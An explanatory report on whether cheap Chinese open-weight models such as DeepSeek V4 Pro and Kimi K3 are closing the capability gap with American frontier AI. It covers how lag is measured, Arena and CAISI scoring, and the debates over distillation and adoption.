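# Do cheap open-weight models show that the frontier AI gap between countries is closing?

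## Open-weight models, the frontier and the releases that started the argument

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1, and companies in China have since released others that score close to the best American systems, often at lower prices. The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell their strongest models only as a service. Some analysts think the Chinese releases show that China is catching up with the United States in AI capability. Others think China is following at a steady distance, borrowing from American developers, or attracting users without closing the capability gap.

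### Weights, and what publishing them allows

The systems at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. A small part of each program is ordinary code, and the rest is an enormous table of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the model trillions of words, while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts the next word badly. Later rounds of training reward good answers and correct solutions. Almost all the expense goes into finding the weights, so anyone who has a copy of them effectively has the model.

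The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model released in April 2026, are easy to copy and share. They take up 865 gigabytes on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post such files (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), and fit on a laptop's disk. Running the model takes a server with several top-end AI chips, but a company or government that has one can use the model without asking DeepSeek or letting it see the questions. It can also train the model further for a special task, sell access to it or remove its refusals, and DeepSeek cannot recall the files.

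Open weights also help testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government, ran V4 Pro on cloud chips itself, so it never had to send its unpublished test questions through DeepSeek's machines. A few months later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its maker had published the weights. They could run only a selection of their tests because of the way the company hosted the model, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

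People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer has approved. The main American families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The developer sets the price, can watch for misuse and can withdraw the model.

Open source requires more than open weights. Open-source software gives the public the code needed to rebuild the program. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the weights together with the training data and training code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses this standard, and Lambert helped build OLMo, one of the few model families that meet it. The well-known Chinese models do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its data that the formal definition of open source requires. This matters for the argument about China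 because outsiders who have a model's weights still cannot look up what its developer trained it on, or whether the training data included answers from American models.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people do nearly anything with the files. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to that model once they pass a threshold of $20 million, according to Lambert. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed the name "Open Weights AI" for models with unrestricted licences and "Weights Available AI" for those with restrictions. RedMonk (2026), a software analyst firm, then sorted forty downloadable models and found that half fell into each category and none met the ministers' definition of open source. Most writers on the gap call both kinds "open-weight",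 since the weights are public either way.

Open-weight models are not always cheap, and reports on Chinese AI use "cheap" in two senses. A model is cheap to train if its developer spent little on the computing that produced the weights. DeepSeek's fame in early 2025 owed much to a low figure for this cost. A model is cheap to use if customers pay little per token, the fragment of a word that developers bill by. Neither implies the other, since a seller can set a low price on a model that was expensive to train in order to win customers. Some open models are not especially cheap to use. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its best model. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

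### Frontier, lag and score gap

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. Both terms are simplifications, because a model can lead in one kind of work and trail in another. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 came first in a July 2026 comparison of how well models build web pages, ahead of every American system. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

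A follower's distance from the frontier can be measured in points or in time. The score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. The research group Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by eight points on its index of general capability. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

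The gap in months and the gap in points can change differently. If progress at the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays four months behind will trail by more points than before. If a test becomes so easy that every good model scores near the maximum, the score gap nearly disappears, however much the models still differ on harder work.

Lag can be measured backward or forward, and people seldom say which they mean. Usually they look backward and measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. They can also look forward and estimate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The backward lag can be worked out, at least roughly, from past results, while the forward lag has to be forecast. When scaling01 calculated both for Chinese models after Kimi K3 appeared, the forward lag was clearly longer, so quoting one figure as the other can make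 China look much closer or much further behind.

### Three different gaps

"The AI gap" can mean the distance between the best open model and the best closed one, whatever country each comes from. It can also mean the distance between the best Chinese and American models, open or closed, or between the models companies have released and those they have running in-house.

The open-closed gap and the China-US gap overlap so much that people treat them as one. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese. So on most dates the best open model has been Chinese and the best closed model American. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months, and Tom's Hardware reported a similar Mozilla estimate as *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* the American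 frontier. Treating the two gaps as the same did little harm there, because the open models being compared were Chinese and the closed ones were American.

Judging Chinese AI by its open models alone can mislead, because some strong Chinese models are closed. Alibaba has published dozens of open Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, released in 2025, only as a service. Even Moonshot's open models start out closed. The company put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, so for about a week and a half nobody could download the best Chinese model, and the best open model was older and weaker.

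Open models also come from outside China. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released Inkling in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, according to *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks as the strongest American open model, about three months behind the leading Chinese one. In Europe, the French company Mistral has published weights since 2023, and a public consortium in Switzerland has released a model along with its data and training code. The gap between open and closed models can therefore change while the gap between countries stays the same. The open-closed gap would close if Amazon published a model as good as Anthropic's best, and widen if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, but neither would change how far China is from the frontier.

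The gap between released and unreleased models is the hardest to see. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company announced it on 7 April as part of a restricted programme, and did not release a model of similar strength for general use, Claude Fable 5, until June. Public releases that spring therefore understated the American frontier. Raschka gives the same warning about his own figures, since laboratories may have reached a given score in private before they sold a model that could match it.

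Chinese companies have unreleased models too. Moonshot AI reported in the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast. Nobody outside the companies knows whether American or Chinese unreleased models are further ahead of their public counterparts. scaling01 suspects the American ones are, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable systems amid legal uncertainty over what those systems can do in hacking and weapons-related science. That guess is reasonable, and if it is right, public comparisons make China look closer to the United States than it is.

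### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Six releases contributed most to the argument. Their sizes are given below as total parameters, which are only a rough guide to running cost because each model divides its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, a method OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier with o1. An analysis from the same month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The investor Tunguz (2026) later called the episode "the open-source answer to the ChatGPT moment". But CAISI, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025 and found them behind American ones in performance,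 cost, security and adoption.

**Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025.** Moonshot's reasoning model has about a trillion parameters. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though less capable than the leading American ones. It drew far less attention than R1, and CAISI counted only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any given token. DeepSeek (2026) advertised performance rivaling the best closed models, and Willison called it "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". CAISI, which included unpublished tests in its evaluation, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. The discrepancy between that estimate and DeepSeek's claim became a dispute in itself.

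Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released **GLM-5.2** in June 2026. It had 753 billion parameters, according to *The Vanishing Moat* by the blogger just-a-tourist, which made it less than half the size of V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, ranked it the best open model at the time and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the two Chinese models performed similarly on hacking tasks to closed models four to seven months older. This gap was narrower than the one AISI had measured through most of 2025.

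Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model to that date. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by stating that America's commanding lead in advanced AI "is gone". Moonshot itself had conceded in its launch announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

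**Kimi K3.1 Pro, October and November 2026.** Moonshot put this model on sale on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 after a much larger second stage of training, so it still has close to three trillion parameters. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. Only Claude Opus 5.5 ranked above K3.1 Pro that day on the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

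American companies had advanced again by the start of December. Their strongest public models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all closed. On 3 December, Raschka used a second Artificial Analysis index, built to keep scores comparable over time, to compare the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Amazon Ergo 323.

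## Four readings of cheap Chinese models

Raschka's comparison of 3 December put the best Chinese model 31 points behind the best American one. People who accept a figure like that still disagree about whether it shows that China is catching up, lagging steadily or borrowing its progress, or whether this contest matters less than the one for users. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in July 2026, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026).

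### The gap has closed, or soon will

The case for catch-up starts with a trend. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts put American AI three or more years ahead, according to Chow. After DeepSeek-R1, people counted the lead in months. When Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model arrived within days of each other in July 2026, Chow wrote that it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". If whatever shrank the lead keeps working, the lead will disappear. Chow credits better algorithms and a strategy of "fast following", and Chinese companies still have both. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, as the article discloses.)

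Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which does not sell models, reached a similar view earlier. In its December 2025 policy brief, *Beyond DeepSeek*, the institute judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up or even pulled ahead, in capability as well as adoption. Its AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed".

Axios, a news site with an interest in striking headlines, argued that China "has shown it can close the gap quickly". American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The article allowed that American companies might pull ahead again with their next models. Its claim about speed is harder to refute than the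 claim that the American lead has gone, because a new American release would not count against it unless the resulting lead lasted.

The rankings have swung a lot since then. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release but ninth by mid-September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. In late October K3.1 Pro climbed back to just below Claude Opus 5.5. The gap is narrowest in the week of a Chinese launch, and most of the articles announcing that China has caught up date from such weeks. In the same ABC News report, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile", which seems fair given how much the ranking moves in two months.

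The long trend has a weakness too, since some of the apparent narrowing may come from a change in how the gap was measured. The starting figure of three years was a guess by experts in 2022, while the later figures come from test scores or from impressions of a single model.

### China follows at a distance

Suppose American models reach one level of ability in January and the next in May, and Chinese models reach the same levels in June and October. The Chinese models would have improved enormously while staying five months behind. Both times, newspapers could truthfully report that China had matched American systems that were recently the best in the world.

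Analysts who think China is following, of whom Epoch AI is the best known, ask whether the lag is shrinking. Rising Chinese scores and impressive Chinese releases don't settle that, because China would produce both even if the lag stayed the same. The usual estimate of the lag is Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and sees the lag growing. Neither organization is disinterested. Epoch AI is a non-profit that has done commissioned work for OpenAI, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls and looks more successful if China falls behind.

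scaling01 argues for measuring the gap in months because its length determines which country has a capability to itself, and for how long. If models keep improving for two or three more years, they may do work that would take a person months or years, and even a short monopoly on such AI programmers would be a large strategic advantage. On this view, a constant lag of a few months becomes more important as the models get better.

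In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. He said Moonshot had claimed performance comparable to the best American models, though Moonshot claimed less than that in its launch announcement. He contrasted the claim with the joint British and American government tests of K3.

UK AISI's finding that open models had drawn closer on hacking tasks fits this reading less well. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the institute's July estimate as a sign that the gap is narrowing, and the institute's series of hacking results does point that way. This is hard to square with CAISI's finding that the gap is growing, unless the two bodies are measuring different things.

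The claim that China has never led also depends on the measure. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* says the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. But it also says the US advantage in coding agents, programs that write and run software over many steps, is large and does not appear to be closing. It attributes this to chip shortages in China, which slow each round of trial and improvement. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects China to lag by up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect. That forecast assumes that chips and copying keep the gap at its current size.

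### The closeness is partly borrowed

Anthropic has made the longest argument that Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of American technology. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives three reasons for this closeness: Chinese researchers are very good, their employers exploit loopholes in the export controls to get American computing power, and they practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it dealt with the loopholes and the distillation.

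On this reading, Chinese models should trail by more than they do, because more computing power has produced most of the gains in AI so far and China has far less of it. Better algorithms could explain the difference, but Anthropic argues that researchers find them by running experiments, which also take computing power, so the country with more chips should pull ahead in algorithms too. The remaining explanations are chips China was not supposed to have and answers it collected from American models, and Washington can obstruct its access to both.

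Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. By these figures, distillation has cut the lead in half. Chhabra gave them on 15 July, the day before Moonshot released K3. His estimate of the current lead can be checked against test results, but the lead without distillation is hypothetical, and the article gives no calculation for it.

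Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) disputes the popular argument that R1 and its successors proved export controls had failed because China had innovated its way around them. It argues that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Since large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, the company concludes that the controls matter more than critics suppose.

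The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put this view more bluntly in a joint report in November 2026, whose foreword accuses Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Republicans chair both committees, and the select committee exists to examine competition with China. Two Washington think tanks that work on national security have made similar arguments. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a large and growing shortage of computing power in China, which developers try to get round by distilling, smuggling chips and renting hardware abroad. SCSP, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

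Anthropic sells closed models that Chinese companies undercut, so anything that holds those companies back helps its business. But it has account records that outsiders lack, so its evidence deserves attention even from people who distrust its motives. Evidence from Reuters also supports the case. The news agency reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

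Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but says they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. Distillation improves a model only up to a point, and Chinese laboratories have published methods that American researchers recognise as original. Chinese researchers' share of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. This objection applies to the weakest step in Anthropic's argument, which attributes everything that chips cannot account for to loopholes and copying. Some of that remainder is surely good engineering, and Anthropic would not deny it, since it put talent on its own list. The disagreement is over how much each factor contributes, and nobody has yet found a convincing way to measure that.

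### The frontier is the wrong contest

Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States staked its AI leadership on having the best models, and that this strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The report was written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that advises on security policy. In this view, China can challenge US leadership without catching up, as long as its models are good enough for most work and cheap and adaptable enough that companies and governments choose them. Hsu goes further in *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, arguing that advances at the frontier mean little if China can commercialise through open models. The bank JPMorganChase describes the two countries as making different bets, the United States on the most capable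 models and China on wide use of "good enough" ones.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes the mechanism in the most detail. Luong wrote it as a staff analyst for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress set up the commission to watch for security risks in the economic relationship, so it has a standing reason to find them. The title refers to two cycles that, in Luong's account, reinforce each other.

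One cycle is digital and starts when a Chinese company publishes its weights. Developers everywhere download them, adapt them and often publish the result. Other Chinese companies can then start from a rival's model and skip the most expensive stage of training. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took a small Alibaba model that handles images and text and trained it further to write captions for videos. The resulting model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. Popular releases also help young companies attract engineers, as well as investors to fund the next round of development.

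The other cycle involves factories, warehouses and robots. Manufacturers adapt open models to particular jobs, and the machines produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers use that data to train better models, which can take on harder jobs. In one Guangdong factory, AI using high-definition camera footage improved quality inspection enough to cut equipment repair rates by 20%, saving about $140,000 a year. Luong thinks such data will become more valuable as developers run out of good public text. Epoch AI expects the leading American companies to run out between 2026 and 2032.

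Small models connect the two cycles. An inspection camera needs a small model that a local firm can adapt in days and run on modest hardware, not a system with three trillion parameters. Luong cites researchers at Nvidia, the American chipmaker, who argue that small models can handle most routine steps in automated work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. Export controls target the chips used to train frontier models, so they barely affect this kind of use. Luong warned Congress that the United States has built its defences around training while China gains from deployment.

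Luong concedes that the best American models were still a step ahead when the paper came out in March 2026. Luong also acknowledges that American services received 93% of worldwide visits to the leading chatbots' websites in August 2025, so Chinese models' popularity with developers had not spread to the public. The paper cites Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, who had complained in the *People's Daily* that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or fell back on it because it lacked chips.

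The digital cycle has better support than the industrial one, though American firms collect some of the gains from Chinese openness. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines need not send the developer money or data. Airbnb and DoorDash, which both use Chinese models, told the House investigators that they had paid the developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. For the industrial cycle, the Guangdong factory shows that AI can pay for itself on a production line, but not that the footage went on to improve anyone else's model. A factory also has reasons to keep such footage private. Luong's central claim is that the gains compound, and so far that is mostly a prediction.

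### What Chinese developers and officials say

Chinese companies express confidence in their models but worry about their supply of chips. Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max in July as a challenger to Claude Fable and GPT, and DeepSeek made similar claims for V4. Yet *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put their country about two years behind the United States in computing power. Baidu's chief executive, quoted by Luong, said that China "probably cannot match the investment of Google and OpenAI in training models", but was closer to the applications. Companies have reason to claim parity when courting customers and to complain of shortage when hoping for state money or looser chip rules.

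Some Chinese scientists dispute that ever-larger training runs are the right goal. Weinan E, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in 2025 that progress would come to depend more on good, varied data than on bigger models. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the same academy, thinks language models must interact with the physical world to understand it. Both positions suit a country with many factories and few advanced chips, but they may still be right.

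Officials talk mainly about openness and use. On 17 July, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang offered to share Chinese technology with the world. Companies also have practical reasons to publish their models' weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets others run the model for users, and still earns the company attention from investors and recruits.

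Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving toward a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If that happens, foreign users would get models further from the frontier than the ones they download now, and the argument from adoption would be somewhat weaker.

### Which readings can be true together

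Several people say China trails the US in AI capability but leads in adoption. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Kyle Chan says Chinese models are generally behind the best American ones but are catching up in global reach because they offer "something like 90% of the capabilities" at a fraction of the cost. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng says American closed models are ahead while China leads in open ones. China can trail in capability and still lead in adoption only while buyers consider its models good enough, and far fewer would if the models fell two years behind.

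Borrowing is also consistent with a steady lag, and may explain it. A company that learns from the leader's outputs can stay close behind while it has access to them, but will find it harder to get ahead. The House committees combine borrowing with the argument from adoption. They say China copies American capabilities and then sells them cheaply to make other countries dependent. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says China pushes open models because it is weaker at the frontier.

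The clearest conflict is between catch-up and a steady lag, because the same gap cannot be both closing and constant. One finding in the House report could support either reading. The foreword says that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by a safe six months in areas such as hacking, because Z.ai's newest open model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. But the chairmen date Mythos Preview to five months earlier. A five-month lag is alarming for anyone who has to defend a network, but it is close to the six months that the chairmen say can no longer be assumed.

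The catch-up and borrowing readings give the same account of the present, but they imply different outcomes if the United States cut off China's access to chips and to answers from American models. Luong and Anthropic disagree about policy. Luong thinks export controls don't address the part of the competition where China is strongest. Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption because it thinks better models win more customers, though it acknowledges in its policy paper that China could overcome having less capable models by putting near-frontier AI to use faster.

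### The facts in dispute

**Which tests count.** K3's uneven results show that whether Chinese models seem to have caught up can depend on the choice of test. Developers can also prepare for public tests. If Chinese models do much worse on questions their developers have never seen, the case that they are catching up is much weaker.

**What the cost figures cover.** If a Chinese company really trained a near-frontier model for a small fraction of American spending, that would show that money and chips matter less than Anthropic believes. A low figure that leaves out failed experiments, staff and hardware would be much weaker evidence of this. Low prices are also ambiguous, because they may partly reflect subsidies. The House chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support.

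**Luong and Anthropic disagree about whether computing power is the main limit on Chinese AI.** Both think China is short of chips, but Luong thinks the shortage pushes Chinese engineers toward more efficient methods and matters little for small models. Anthropic expects the shortage to hold China back more each year, as AI systems do more of the research used to build new ones. If China fell further behind as its shortage grew, that would support Anthropic's view.

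**How much depends on distillation.** In July, Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped Chinese companies distil its models. If those companies depended heavily on that access, their progress should slow once it becomes harder to get. K3.1 Pro came close to the top of the rankings three months later, with no sign of a slowdown. But it is only one model, and Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected before the crackdown.

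**What adoption shows.** Developers download Chinese models in huge numbers, while the public mostly visits American chatbots. Download counts include people who tried a model once, and sales figures exclude firms that run one every day without paying for it. Even an accurate count of users would not show whether their use helps Chinese developers build better models, as Luong's thesis requires.

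## How test scores are turned into months of lag

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, and estimates of its distance behind the American frontier soon ranged from two months to eight. CAISI noted that DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 2.2 months using Artificial Analysis's general index, while CAISI's own tests gave eight months. Estimating a lag requires choosing which models to compare, which tests to use, how to combine the results, and whether to state the distance in points or in months. Those choices, rather than counting errors, account for most of the range between Stanford's "2.7%" and CAISI's eight months.

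### Which models count, and from what date

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figure from Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points there, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a gap of 39 points. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, had 1,454, so the gap between open and closed models was 49 points. Chinese companies dominated open releases that year, but Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was closed.

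The choice mattered more in 2024, when the strongest open models were American. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B equal to the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-closed gap was zero for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. China was still behind the United States, since the smallest gap Epoch AI has measured between the two countries is four months.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 September. Moonshot sold access to Kimi for twelve days before it published the weights on 4 November. Raschka, who studies open models, uses the date the weights came out and gets a lag of 64 days. A comparison between countries should use the date customers could first use the model, which makes the lag 52 days.

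Measuring lag from the end of training instead of from release would change the figures much more. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It also assumes that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026. If that is right, 114 days passed before the public could use Claude Fable 5. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would then be almost four months further behind than its release date suggests, minus any time its own developer held it before release. Companies seldom publish the date training ended, so nearly all estimates use release dates.

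### Which tests

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter, because several groups measured it using much the same method. Each looked for the closed model that GLM-5.2 had matched, then checked how old that model was.

yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. Cloutier and colleagues used tests of long tasks for AI agents and found that GLM-5.2 had passed GPT-5.2 six months after that model's release in December 2025. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, depending on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks.

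Epoch AI's newer estimates also cover single skills. In October 2026 Epoch put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. A month earlier it had put open models about seven months behind in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. Both lags are longer than the four months Epoch estimated for general capability in May, but they don't show that the general lag has grown, because Epoch has not repeated the general measurement. The July UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't show this either, as it covered only hacking.

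The difference between the two estimates of V4 Pro's lag, two months and eight months, is harder to explain by subject matter, since both sets of tests were broad. CAISI's tests included questions that developers could not have seen, which may explain part of the difference.

### What "2.7%" means

Arena scores work like chess ratings. Only the difference between two scores matters, and it gives the chance that users will prefer one model's answer to the other's:

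chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A difference of 39 points gives 0.556, so in March 2026 users comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Dola-Seed would have preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were evenly matched. The lead was real but small, and most people would not notice it in a handful of conversations.

Stanford got 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. That percentage has no clear meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the two models would have 503 and 464 points and the gap would be 8.4%, but users would still prefer Claude 56% of the time. The report also gives two percentages for the 49-point gap between open and closed models. Its highlights say 3.3%, which comes from dividing by the higher score, and the main text says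 3.4%, which comes from dividing by the lower one.

Stanford's series is easier to read as chances of winning. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, which means it would have won 73% of votes between them. By August 2024 the lead had fallen to seven points, or 51% of votes, but in March 2026 the closed model's share was back up to 57%. China's DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, but thirteen months later the American lead was 39 points. The gap between the two countries, which Stanford HAI called "effectively closed", had narrowed since 2023 but widened since February 2025.

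Some press reports made the percentage more misleading by comparing it with figures on a different scale. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in test results, while the 2.7% is a fraction of an Arena score, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much China gained.

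Arena also has a limit that calculation can't correct, because votes record only which answer people preferred. When both models handle an everyday request well, the votes split almost evenly, even if one model is much better at hard tasks. Stanford's report also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site. So a model that wins only 56% of votes could still be much better than its rival at a task such as repairing a large program.

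### How CAISI combines its tests

CAISI wanted one number for ability across hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A plain average of test scores would have depended on how hard each test was, so CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to grade exams. Item response theory uses students' answers to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are.

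In CAISI's version each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ (theta), and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the difference is zero and the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them from a table of which tasks each model solved, covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table.

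CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 200-point gain roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 75% of the time has odds of three to one. A 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten, so a 200-point gain multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1,260. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. GPT-5.5 therefore has roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any task, whatever its difficulty. What that does to the success rate depends on where V4 Pro starts:

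| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The bottom row shows why easy tests make models look alike. The same difference in ability between the two models produces a 51-point gap on hard tasks but only a nine-point gap on tasks V4 Pro nearly always solves.

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that V4 Pro's lead of about 200 points over the earlier Kimi K2.5 made a task three times more likely to be solved, but a lead of that size triples the odds. If Kimi solved a task half the time, tripling its odds would raise the probability to 75%, or 1.5 times as high. The probability would nearly triple only on tasks that Kimi almost always failed.

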